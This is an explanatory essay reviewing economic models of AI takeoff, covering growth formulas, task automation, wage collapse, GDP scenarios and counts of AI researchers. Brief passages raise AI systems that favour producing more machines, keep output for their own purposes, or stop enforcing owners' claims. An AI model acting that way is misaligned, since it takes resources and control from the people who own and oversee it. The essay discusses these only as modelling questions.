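# How economic models of AI takeoff represent AI systems and people, and whether those representations are valid

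## What a takeoff model contains and where its agents enter

An AI takeoff is a period in which progress in artificial intelligence speeds up sharply because AI helps to produce more AI. In economic models of takeoff, the whole economy's output also starts to grow faster. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) traces the idea to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines, a result he called an "intelligence explosion".

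Economists came to AI takeoff with tools they had built to explain why rich countries have grown at a fairly steady rate for two centuries. Those tools divide the economy into people, who make choices, and machines, which people use. AI does not fit neatly into either category, because it can do work that only people used to do, yet a company can buy more of it as it buys trucks. Anyone who models a takeoff therefore has to choose a representation of AI and another of people. A representation is the set of simplified traits that stands in for the real thing in the model. Even a very small model can show how much depends on this choice.

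### Output, saving and the labour limit

A growth model starts from a production function, a formula for how much an economy can produce with what it has. The usual form is Y = A × F(K, L), where output Y depends on capital K (machines, buildings, computers), labour L, and technology A, which covers everything that lets the same inputs yield more. Economists normally assume constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling both capital and labour doubles output. In *Economic growth under transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2020) justify this by imagining a second Earth with the same workers and machines, which would presumably produce as much as the first. Doubling capital alone raises output by less, just as a second laptop helps a typist less than the first did.

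People consume part of output and save the rest, and saving pays for new capital. If they save a share s of output Y, and a share d of capital K wears out each year, next year's capital is K + sY − dK. More capital means more output, which means more saving and more capital. Labour usually stops this loop from driving growth for ever, because savings can't be turned into extra workers.

How much labour limits growth from accumulating capital depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If machines become 1% cheaper relative to wages and firms respond by raising their ratio of machines to workers by ε%, the elasticity is ε. At zero, inputs work only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels. At infinity, firms buy whichever is cheaper. When the elasticity is below 1, output can never pass a ceiling proportional to the amount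 of labour, however much capital accumulates. At exactly 1 there is no ceiling, but growth from capital alone slows towards zero. Above 1, capital can sustain growth by itself, as long as saving more than replaces the capital that wears out.

The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour seems to be below one today. Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. The published estimates average 0.9, but correcting for publication bias and weaknesses of method lowers the mean to 0.3. Rich countries have kept growing anyway because technology has made each worker more productive, by about 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution according to Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*.

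Labour was more flexible for most of human history, because population rose along with output. Over the very long run, growth sped up. Ord recounts that the economist Michael Kremer found the growth rate to be roughly proportional to the number of people alive. Much of the case for an economic takeoff rests on the idea that AI could let economies produce more labour again, without the twenty years it takes for a person to grow up.

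### People as agents, machines as objects

An agent, in an economic model, is anything with an objective and choices. In ordinary growth models only people qualify. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, laid out the conventional division of roles before proposing to drop it:

| | People | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| What they supply | Labour | Capital services |
| What they absorb | Consumption | Investment |
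| What governs their behaviour | Preferences | Technology |
| How their numbers change | Population growth, often at a constant rate | Investment less wear |

"Absorb" is a neutral term for an entity's use of output to maintain, improve or multiply itself, so it covers both a family's groceries and a server's replacement parts. Economists usually separate the two because they treat the groceries as the purpose of production and the parts as a cost. They write a person's preferences as a utility function, a formula that ranks outcomes, and assume that the person picks the outcome that scores highest. They represent a machine by a technology, which determines what it produces when someone uses it, and give it no utility function.

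For AI every row of the table is open. So is ownership, which the table can leave out because in an ordinary model people own the machines and nobody owns the people. A modeller has to settle:

- what AI supplies, which may be tools for workers, labour in place of workers, or new ideas, and how closely its labour matches the human kind
- what it absorbs (chips, electricity, repairs), and whether that is a cost to its owner or something closer to consumption
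- what governs its behaviour: a technology, an owner's instructions, goals of its own, or traits that competition has favoured
- how its numbers grow, and what holds them back
- who owns it, and therefore who receives its income and decides how much to reinvest

A model can combine answers from different columns of the table. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026), "artificial labour" is like labour in production because it performs tasks that would otherwise need human workers. Investors can also build more of it and keep the proceeds, which makes it like capital in accumulation and ownership.

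### An economy that can build its own labour

An example economy produces output Y = K^0.4 (L + M)^0.6, where K is capital, L is human labour and M is machine labour. Machine labour is AI that does exactly what human workers do, so the formula adds it to L. One unit of output buys one unit of K or one unit of M. People save 25% of output, and 5% of the stock of K and M wears out each year. The human workforce is fixed at L = 1, and technology never improves.

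Suppose first that nobody knows how to build machine labour, so M = 0.

| Capital | Output | Saved | Worn out | Growth of output over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 7.6% |
| 5 | 1.90 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 1.8% |
| 10 | 2.51 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.5% |
| 14.6 | 2.92 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0% |

The economy grows quickly at first, then slows. Wear rises in proportion to capital, but output and saving rise more slowly because the same workers are spread over more equipment. At 14.6 units of capital, all saving goes to replacing worn-out equipment, and growth stops.

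Now let investors build M. They will divide their money so that the last unit spent on equipment and the last unit spent on machine labour add equally to output. An extra unit of equipment adds 0.4Y/K, and an extra unit of labour of either kind adds 0.6Y/(L + M). The two are equal when K is two-thirds of L + M. Once M is far larger than L, that means putting 40% of the stock into equipment and 60% into machine labour. Substituting those shares into the production function gives

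Y = 0.4^0.4 × 0.6^0.6 × (K + M) ≈ 0.51 (K + M).

Output is now proportional to the stock, so returns no longer diminish. Each unit of stock yields 0.51 units of output a year, and a quarter of that output goes into new stock. This investment adds 12.8% to the stock each year and wear removes 5%, so growth settles near 7.8% and output doubles about every nine years. Economists call this an AK economy, after the formula Y = AK.

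The stalled economy and the growing one have the same production function, saving rate, depreciation rate and fixed level of technology. They differ only in whether savings can buy labour. Robert Solow, whose 1956 paper *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* is the basis for this style of model, wrote that all theory rests on assumptions that are not quite true, and that realism matters most in the "crucial" ones, on which the conclusions depend sensitively. How a model represents AI is a crucial assumption in this sense, because it determines whether savings can buy labour.

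Other assumptions matter less. The function in the example has an elasticity of 1 between capital and total labour, a form that Gechert and colleagues say the evidence emphatically rejects. But growth still settles at 7.5% if there is no substitution at all and each unit of labour works with exactly one unit of equipment. Investors then split the stock evenly, and output is half of K + M.

The assumption that M and L are perfect substitutes matters far more. If half of the labour input has to stay human, so that Y = K^0.4 M^0.3 L^0.3, output still levels off, though at about 8.7 rather than the 2.9 it reaches without AI.

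Growth also depends on the price of machine labour. If a unit of it cost five units of output instead of one, growth would fade to zero even though the machines were perfect substitutes for people. At a little under a fifth of a unit, growth would reach 30% a year. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts dollar figures on nearly the same model, using American data. There, growth passes 30% if an AI worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the saving rate. At a saving rate of 25%, that is about $21,000. The paper estimates the cost at $15,000, based on hardware prices at the time and a rough guess at the computing power of the human brain, which is the weakest part of the calculation. Robin Hanson had worked out a related case in 2001, with land included and the productivity of capital doubling every two years. According to Trammell and Korinek's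 guide, growth in Hanson's model jumps from 4.3% a year to 45% once robots become cheap enough to use as workers.

The formula leaves out ownership because it applies a single saving rate to everyone, but ownership still matters. Human workers earn 60% of output when M = 0, and their share approaches zero as M grows, so the decision to reinvest passes to whoever owns the machines. In the example, those owners must save more than 9.8% of output, or the stock wears out faster than they replace it. Edhan and Hellman therefore give workers, owners of capital and owners of artificial labour separate saving rates, and ask when the owners' saving alone is enough to keep automation advancing.

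### Fast growth and explosive growth

Growth of 7.8% a year would be extraordinary for a rich country, but it is not explosive. In the strict sense, growth is explosive only if its rate keeps rising. Erdil and Besiroglu instead call any growth above 30% a year explosive, so a steady 35% would meet their definition but not the strict one.

If technology improves by 2% a year, human labour alone gives steady growth of about 3.3%, but machine labour makes growth explosive because better technology raises the rate at which the stock reproduces itself. After 35 years, technology (A) has doubled and the stock grows by about 20% a year. After another 35 years, it grows by 46% a year. Trammell and Korinek imagine robots that double their numbers in one year and triple them in the next.

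A limited supply of land or minerals can turn accelerating growth back into steady growth. In Trammell and Korinek's formula, if natural resources are fixed and earn a constant 5% of income, output grows twenty times as fast as technology improves. If technology improves by 2% a year, output grows by a constant 40% a year. They regard the lack of acceleration as something of a technicality at such speeds, and for most practical purposes it would be.

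Growth can also accelerate so fast that the formula gives infinite output at a definite date. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) contains a model in which this happens because the productivity of capital rises with output. In the example, if A rose as any positive power of Y, output would grow more than in proportion to the stock, and the growth rate would keep rising. Ord suggests reading the infinity as a sign that something missing from the model must take over before that date.

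Ord also shows how easily a modeller can produce such a date by accident. A common equation makes the rate of improvement proportional to A^r. If r is 1, A grows exponentially, and if r is even slightly above 1, A reaches infinity in finite time. The equation cannot represent cases in between, such as a rate of improvement of A log A, where A grows faster than any exponential but is still finite at every date.

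### Five representations of AI

Economists represent AI in several ways. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) treats AI as capital that people own and lets technology automate ever more complex tasks. AI can also be a workforce counted in human equivalents, where one unit is the AI that does one person's work. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) studies what follows when AI takes over the research that improves it. Hanson has written at length about emulations, hypothetical computer copies of particular human brains that would think and behave like the originals. Korinek treats AI, like people, as an agent with its own goals and its own share of output. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models AI as a population under selection, in which machines that skew production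 towards making more machines can displace those that serve efficient production.

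## AI as capital owned by people

Economists usually treat AI as capital, a machine that performs tasks for its owner. This matches current law. Companies own AI models and the data centres that run them, the profits go to shareholders and lenders, and an AI system can't hold property or demand a wage. Treating AI as capital also lets economists fit economic models to data, because governments have recorded investment, wages and capital's share of income for decades.

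Economists who model AI as capital owned by people need no theory of AI minds. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the knowledge of how to turn computing power into every kind of work that people do. Each kind of work requires a certain amount of computation, and the model needs no other fact about the system that does it. In *Discussion*, a comment on Restrepo's work, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) commend this economic definition because it makes rigorous discussion possible. Economists can also easily include unreliable AI in such models by treating a system that makes mistakes or cuts corners as a machine that produces less per dollar.

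### Dividing work into tasks

Most models of this kind start by dividing work into tasks. Machines or people can do automated tasks, and only people can do the rest. *What will our economic future look like?*, an online guide by Anthropic, gives the example of a nurse who draws blood, charts vital signs, orders supplies and bathes patients. AI might take over the charting and ordering but not the bathing. The tasks complement one another, so extra charts are of little use if nobody bathes the patients.

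Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much computation a machine needs to perform them, and assume that machines steadily become able to perform tasks higher in the ranking. Their tasks are much smaller than the entries in a job description. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling a theory, preparing a slide and reading the expressions on students' faces. They argue that at this scale, new jobs such as prompt engineering only recombine old tasks, so the list of tasks can stay fixed.

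Call the automated fraction of tasks Φ. Capital K spreads evenly over the automated tasks, so each gets K/Φ. Workers L spread over the others, so each gets L/(1 − Φ). Output is

Y = A × [Φ (K/Φ)^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − Φ) (L/(1 − Φ))^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)),

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks and is below 1. The formula holds as long as an automated task gets more capital than a human task gets labour. While it does, labour is scarce, and a worker earns more than a unit of capital.

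Automating one more task has two opposing effects on wages. Abundant machines replace scarce workers on that task, which raises output and makes the remaining human work more valuable. But the displaced workers crowd into fewer tasks, which makes each worker's labor less valuable. The first effect is larger initially, so wages rise, but the second later outweighs it and wages fall.

In one of Korinek and Suh's examples there are ten units of capital per worker, tasks complement each other strongly (σ = 0.2), and the amount of capital never changes. Their formula gives these values, with output and wages set to 1 before automation:

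| Share of tasks automated | Output | Wage | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | 100% |
| 82% | 8.2 | 6.8 | 84% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 | 14% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Wages peak when machines can do a little over 80% of tasks. They then fall by 85% while machines take over another 9%. By then, people have so few tasks to themselves that some workers return to tasks that machines also do, and a worker earns the same as a unit of capital.

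The 80% figure is specific to this example. In Korinek and Suh's other example, with equal amounts of capital and labour and σ = 0.5, the same formula gives a peak at about 30%.

### The race between automation and capital accumulation

In reality capital would not stay fixed. Automation raises the return on capital, so people build more of it, and a larger stock of machines makes workers scarce again. Wages therefore depend on whether capital accumulates fast enough to keep up with automation. Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of this race:

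| Scenario | Pace of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | They rise roughly with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, with a long tail left over | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

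In the baseline AGI scenario, economic growth settles at 18% a year after the collapse.

If some tasks always remain for people, Korinek and Suh's formulas also give the fastest rate of automation at which wages can keep growing. With the values from their simulations, faster automation speeds up wage growth until machines take over 9% of the remaining tasks each year. Between 9% and 18%, wages still grow, but faster automation slows their growth because capital can't accumulate fast enough. Above 18%, wages fall to what a unit of capital earns and stay there. If machines eventually perform every task, wages end up at that level however much people save.

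Scarce resources make the outlook for workers worse. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource, such as minerals, that earns 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. A society could help workers by choosing to reserve jobs such as judge or priest for people. If it reserved enough jobs, wages could keep growing after machines became able to do everything.

Trammell and Korinek qualify the wage collapse in the 2025 revision of their review. They consider the early rise in wages robust, because automating a few tasks concentrates labour on the others. How far wages eventually fall depends on how much a worker can produce compared with a machine once machines can do everything. Today's data can't settle this, because two versions of the formula can fit the present economy equally well and give different wages under full automation. Korinek and Suh assume that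 a unit of labour and a unit of capital do the same amount of work on any automated task. The collapse is therefore a real possibility in the task model, but its depth comes largely from that assumption.

### Wages tied to the cost of computing

Workers fare less badly in Restrepo's model. It separates "bottleneck" work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, which need not. His examples of bottlenecks include producing energy, advancing science and maintaining national security. He suggests that hospitality, crafts, customer support and academic economics may be supplementary.

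AI ends up doing all the bottleneck work. If people alone did some of it, everything else would grow while that work stood still, and its price would rise until automating it paid. People may keep some supplementary work, but only while they are cheaper than the computing power that would replace them. Total output approaches a simple sum when every kind of work is a bottleneck:

Y = A × (computing power + the computing power needed to replace every worker).

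Each worker earns the value of the computing power that their labour saves. Someone whose skills are hard to reproduce can therefore earn a lot, and Restrepo concludes that average wages would be higher than before AGI.

But wages no longer grow in step with the economy. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second for a human brain and about 10^21 for all the world's computers, so by this count people still supply most of the total computing power. Computers may eventually reach as many as 10^54 operations per second. Labour's share of income would be close to zero long before then.

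### What holds across models

In nearly all of the many such models that Trammell and Korinek review, growth speeds up sharply and labour's share of income falls towards zero once machines replace workers well enough in production, as in the example economy that could build its own labour. They found one exception, in which machines build machines but consumer goods still need labour, and the elasticity of substitution between machines and labour is exactly 1. Labour then keeps a constant share of income while growth takes off. They set this case aside because it depends on that exact value.

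Wages are much less certain:

- If machines are good but imperfect substitutes for people, wages rise quickly, because a huge stock of machines makes the remaining differences valuable.
- If they are perfect substitutes, wages stagnate or grow at their old slow rate.
- If robots improve quickly, investors may buy robots instead of equipment for human workers. Wages then fall unless technology in human jobs improves fast enough to compensate.
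- If land or another resource is fixed and machines are perfect substitutes, wages can fall towards zero.

Trammell and Korinek point out that spending on horses and sailboats has not approached zero, even though engines replaced them for most purposes. Demand for human services might survive in the same way, but theory can't determine the price of those services.

This kind of takeoff could happen without a breakthrough that makes robots cheap. If people can build machines that do all work at some price, rising wages will eventually make those machines profitable. In 2021, the economist William Nordhaus tested for an approaching takeoff and found no sign of one. Growth was not accelerating, and capital and labour were still complements. Updating his analysis to 2025 does not change those conclusions. Trammell and Korinek warn that a takeoff driven by automated research might barely show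 up in such statistics beforehand, so this evidence mainly counts against a takeoff that builds up gradually through production.

### GDP in 2030, from $34 trillion to $44 trillion

Forecasts differ widely even among economists who agree that AI is capital. The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (*Economic Policy*, 2025). Acemoglu used Hulten's theorem, a standard result that gives the productivity gain as the cost saving on each task multiplied by that task's share of the economy.

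Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, use the same theorem in the technical report behind Anthropic's guide. They describe three scenarios for the United States and attach no probabilities to them. These are the main assumptions and results:

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Share of tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
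| How often people use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain when they do | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results for 2030** | | | |
| GDP, in 2025 prices | $34.1 trillion | $36.3 trillion | $44.4 trillion |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
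| Average wage compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The scenarios also differ in how hard it is for displaced workers to change occupation and how quickly growing occupations advertise jobs. All three start from the same estimates for mid-2026, when AI affected 14% of tasks and people used it for about a tenth of the work in those tasks.

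Most of the spread comes from multiplying three inputs, none of which differs by more than a factor of three between the modest and extreme scenarios. They are the first two rows of the table and the gain per use in logarithms, which is 0.30 in the modest scenario and 0.80 in the extreme one. Multiplying their product by labour's 60% share of income gives a productivity gain for the whole economy of roughly 0.7% in the modest scenario and 14% in the extreme one, a twentyfold difference. Investment then widens the gap in GDP.

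Korinek and colleagues describe the 1.6% gain in the modest scenario as only slightly higher than Acemoglu's estimate. Anthropic reports that some economists who reviewed a draft thought even this scenario understates what the data already show. The substantial scenario is in line with the forecasts that banks and consultancies made in 2023, and close to what the public expects. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults about AI, and the median GDP gain implied by their answers was 8.6%.

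Some reviewers criticized the extreme scenario as a thought experiment, while more than one thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. The model can't produce explosive growth because it leaves out rapid advances in robotics and doesn't let research make AI better at automating work. According to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Anthropic's economists think the next year or two could reveal which path the economy is on, though unrelated shocks might hide the early signs.

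Korinek and colleagues represent the race between automation and capital accumulation with a single number, the elasticity of capital supply. They assume that the capital stock rises by 3% for every 1% rise in the price of renting capital. If it rose by only 1%, the average wage in their extreme scenario would be 9.2% lower than without AI. If investors supplied any amount of capital at an unchanged price, the average wage would be 30.1% higher. Whether the average worker gains or loses therefore depends on this elasticity, which nobody has measured for an AI boom.

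Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people see these scenarios, because it sells the technology they describe. In August, Fortune (2026) relayed a report that the company, then said to be close to a stock-market listing, was preparing to tell investors that its potential market is worth more than $30 trillion, roughly the GDP of the United States. Large forecasts help that pitch. Some academic researchers in this area also have ties to the company. Korinek works there, and Restrepo discloses that he sits on its Economic Advisory Council. Korinek and colleagues publish their equations and include a scenario in which AI matters little, and anyone can change the inputs in the online tool. This makes the arithmetic easy to check, but the choice of inputs for 2030 deserves more suspicion because those are mostly assumptions.

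### Who receives the income, and who enforces ownership

When a model treats AI as capital owned by people, all income goes to people by construction, because payments to workers and owners add up to total output. The only output that goes to the machines is what their owners spend on building, running and replacing them, which they do for profit. The accounts have no category for an AI system that keeps some of its output for its own purposes.

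Korinek and Suh use a representative household, one imagined consumer who supplies all the labour and owns all the capital. When wages collapse in their simulations, this household gets richer, because its income from capital rises by more than its wages fall. Someone with no savings would get poorer, because they would have no income from capital to make up for the lost wages.

In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, total labour income is almost the same as it would be without AI, so nearly all of the gain in GDP goes to owners of capital. Office workers, managers and professionals together earn 31% less than they otherwise would. A transfer of about 9% of GDP would make up their loss and still leave everyone else more than 20% better off. Korinek and colleagues note that there is no precedent for transfers on this scale in response to technological change.

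Over a longer period, ownership could become more concentrated. The economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality keeps rising unless governments stop it. Most economists doubted this, partly because machines and workers have been complements, so as the rich accumulate capital, its return falls relative to wages, which limits inequality. If machines replace workers, that limit disappears. In their essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel ask whether Piketty was wrong about the past but will be right about the future, according to a summary by Askwho Casts AI, a podcast that recorded the essay.

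All of this assumes that owners keep what they own. Critics can object that property is only as secure as the courts, police and governments that enforce it. Those institutions depend on political support, and ordinary people have much of their political power because the economy and the state need their work. If labour's share of income falls towards zero, voters might tax or seize the machines while they still can, or a small group that controls the machines might stop respecting everyone else's shares and pensions. In either case, income would be distributed differently than in the model.

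Modellers can reply that they may take institutions as given, provided they say so. Korinek and colleagues do this by listing political economy and catastrophic risks among the forces they omit. A forecast of who would gain under present rules is useful even if the rules later change, because governments need such a forecast to decide whether to change them.

That reply works well for a forecast that ends in 2030, when people still earn 45% of income even in the most extreme case. It is much weaker for the distant future that Restrepo describes, in which AI does all bottleneck work, with or without people alongside. His examples of such work include policing and national security, so the owners' claim to the income would depend on AI systems enforcing it as instructed, which Restrepo assumes they will do.

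## AI as a workforce counted in human equivalents

Many forecasters treat AI as a number of workers instead of a kind of capital. They count it in human equivalents and put the total where the number of human workers or researchers used to stand. The basic conversion is simple:

human equivalents = available computing power ÷ computing power needed to do one person's work.

The estimates Restrepo cites for the computing power of a human brain differ by a factor of 100, so if software could match the brain, all the world's computers would amount to somewhere between 1,000 and 100,000 people. Better software lowers the computing power needed per worker, so the AI workforce can grow even without new chips.

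A human equivalent resembles a person only in supplying labour. It earns no wage, buys nothing and has no preferences. Whoever controls the computers decides how many AI workers to run and what they work on.

### The case for counting researchers

Economists counted researchers long before anyone proposed to automate them. In the standard model, which the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, technology A improves at the rate

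growth rate of A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β),

where R is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β captures the fact that ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Growth can stay steady only if the number of researchers keeps rising.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) fits this model to history with λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4. Research effort grew by about 4% a year between 1930 and 2015, so the formula gives technological growth of 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4 = 1.25% a year. With these values, each time technology doubles, the world needs about nine times as many researchers to keep it growing at the same rate.

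A forecaster can add AI researchers to R. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that if AI research effort matched human effort and the number of effective researchers then grew fivefold every year, technology would be about 50 times better after a decade. That improvement would take more than 300 years at the usual pace.

Human equivalents are attractive mainly because they connect forecasts about chips and software to a theory of growth that economists have tested against decades of data. The count is crude, but so is the count of human researchers, which adds together Nobel laureates and lab assistants. A defender can argue that if economists can accept that crudeness in growth theory, they can accept an approximate count of AI researchers too.

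Counting AI systems as workers also lets economists model AI that improves itself. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that once AI automates AI research, feedback could overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Suppose a fixed stock of chips can run a number of AI researchers proportional to A^η. Substituting this number for R makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λη − β). If λη is greater than β, every improvement makes the next one come sooner.

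### The Full Takeoff Model

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, first published in 2023, included this kind of count in a model of the whole economy. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* describes three production functions, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines capital, human labour and "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for software quality. Output pays for more chips and research, research makes hardware and software more efficient, and larger training runs let AI automate more tasks.

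Davidson ran the model many times with different inputs. In the median run, AI could do all cognitive work by 2045. The median time for AI to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them was 3.6 years. The model's structure has lasted better than its 2045 date, and GATE, a later model from the research group Epoch AI, adds households and investors to a similar design.

### Feedback across an innovation network

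In later work with Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026), Davidson replaces the single equation for research with an innovation network, in which research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive. For example, better software might help engineers design chips, and better chips can run more AI software researchers.

Automating research activates two feedback loops in this network:

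- In the technological loop, progress in one research sector speeds up research in the others, which then speeds up the first.
- In the economic loop, better technology raises output, and higher output pays for more research.

Davidson and colleagues find that growth becomes explosive when the two loops together outweigh diminishing returns to ideas. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a 1% improvement in software raises software's growth rate by 0.7% by providing better AI researchers, but lowers it by 1% because the remaining ideas are harder to find. The net effect is −0.3%, so software progress slows down. Hardware progress slows down for the same reason.

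Neither sector can sustain an explosion alone, because each 1% improvement lowers its own growth rate by 0.3%. If each 1% improvement in one sector also raises the other's growth rate by 0.2%, then when both improve by 1%, each one's growth rate changes by −0.3% + 0.2% = −0.1%. Progress still slows with this technological loop alone. If an economic loop is added, in which each 1% improvement in either sector pays for enough extra research to raise both growth rates by 0.1%, the total becomes −0.1% + 0.1% + 0.1% = +0.1%, and growth accelerates.

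For two sectors that would each slow down alone, the general condition is

(effect of software on hardware) × (effect of hardware on software) > (software's shortfall) × (hardware's shortfall),

where a sector's shortfall is how much its own growth rate falls after a 1% improvement, once the economic loop has done its part. In the example, 0.3 × 0.3 is greater than 0.2 × 0.2. A strong link in one direction can therefore make up for a weak link in the other, but if either link is missing, the two sectors can't rescue each other.

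Davidson and colleagues also simulate an economy using trends in AI progress. When AI fully automates software research and 5% of work in other sectors, the simulation reaches a singularity within six years, meaning the point where the formula gives infinite output.

If tasks combine with an elasticity of substitution of 1, total research effort is proportional to AI labour raised to the power of the automated share. A millionfold increase in AI labour then doubles research effort in a sector where AI does only 5% of the tasks, because 1,000,000^0.05 is about 2. Software can improve by very large factors, so automating even a small share of research in other sectors can add a lot to their growth.

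An elasticity below 1 would make the remaining human tasks a tighter bottleneck. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if AI takes over tasks fast enough. But the simulation assumes that software research is already fully automated, so it does not estimate when AI companies might reach that point.

### What a million copies are worth

Models that count researchers usually assume that the speed of research is proportional to N^p, where N is the number of researchers and p corresponds to λ. A million copies of an AI researcher would speed up research 1,000-fold if p is 0.5, but only about 63-fold if p is 0.3.

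With either value, every doubling of N speeds up research by the same proportion, however large N already is. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this is implausible. Two identical factories make twice as many goods as one, but two research teams that do the same work produce only one set of ideas. Extra researchers help only if they can work on different tasks at the same time and combine the results.

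Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them, test them and then repeat the process. Experiments in AI research also have steps that must wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments to run at once, but they don't shorten any single experiment.

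Trammell therefore adds "parallelization technology", which is anything that lets many researchers work usefully at the same time, such as a simulator that lets engineers test many changes at once or software that coordinates a team of AI agents. Effective research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or parallelization technology. If today's tools could keep only 10,000 researchers usefully busy and p were 0.5, 10,000 copies would make research 100 times faster, and a million copies would make it no faster than that.

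The ceiling can rise as technology improves, so the outcome depends on how quickly it rises:

| How fast parallelization technology improves | Result once AI automates research |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as the number of effective researchers | The explosion happens as in the standard model |
| More slowly than that, but faster than technology in general | The explosion still happens, but more slowly |
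| Only fast enough to sustain exponential growth | Growth may be faster, but it does not keep accelerating |

Forecasters often argue for an explosion by showing that AI algorithms have improved faster than the research effort behind them has grown. Trammell accepts that this is necessary, but it isn't sufficient, because we can't infer from the history of small human teams how well enormous AI teams would work together.

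*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* shows how much the effect of adding researchers depends on whether λ stays constant. With λ fixed at 0.75, ten million times as many researchers would speed up research almost 180,000-fold. If the researchers do the easily divided work first, so that each addition helps proportionally less, the same increase raises technological growth only from 1.5% to 19.6% a year, or about 13-fold, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find.

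Trammell himself makes several good replies to his argument. AI systems doing research can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs directly, so they may be much easier to coordinate than people. Each could also become more intelligent, which would speed up research without adding to their number. Trammell still thinks automating research will probably produce a technological explosion, but he considers the usual evidence for it, and especially for its timing, incomplete.

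Copies are also weaker as a research team because they tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Similarly, if the errors in a set of estimates have a correlation of 0.1 with one another, the average of a million estimates is no more accurate than the average of ten independent ones. Running more copies does not make a team more varied, though developers may eventually find other ways to make AI teams more varied than human ones.

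Nobody has measured how many AI agents can usefully do research in parallel. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time, and recording the group size at which additional agents mostly duplicate work. Until someone does this, a model that multiplies the number of researchers by a million extrapolates far beyond its data.

### Uneven skills

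The count also assumes that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one, which would be a problem even if AI researchers coordinated perfectly. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that in the standard model, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In the same way, the model assumes that enough copies of a weak AI system can replace a strong one.

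Tadepalli replaces the single count with two quantities. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power. Research tasks complement one another, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61, so the tasks that only people can do hold back the rest. Tadepalli's formula gives these values for total research capacity, where human researchers without AI produce 1:

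| Share of tasks AI can do | 10 AI researchers per human | 1,000 per human | 1,000,000 per human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11 | 207 | 364 |
| 99% | 11 | 959 | 92,000 |

A million AI researchers per human can produce a sixfold increase or a 92,000-fold one. If AI can do only half the tasks, going from a thousand AI researchers per human to a million adds almost nothing. With only ten per human, raising the share of tasks AI can do beyond about 91% adds nothing, because the same computing power has to cover more work.

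An explosion therefore needs fast progress in both capability and efficiency. Tadepalli measures each by its return to research, the number of times it doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Capability doubles when the ceiling that human tasks place on research doubles. Both returns must be greater than 1. Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion happens in 49% of simulations that draw values from the whole range of uncertainty.

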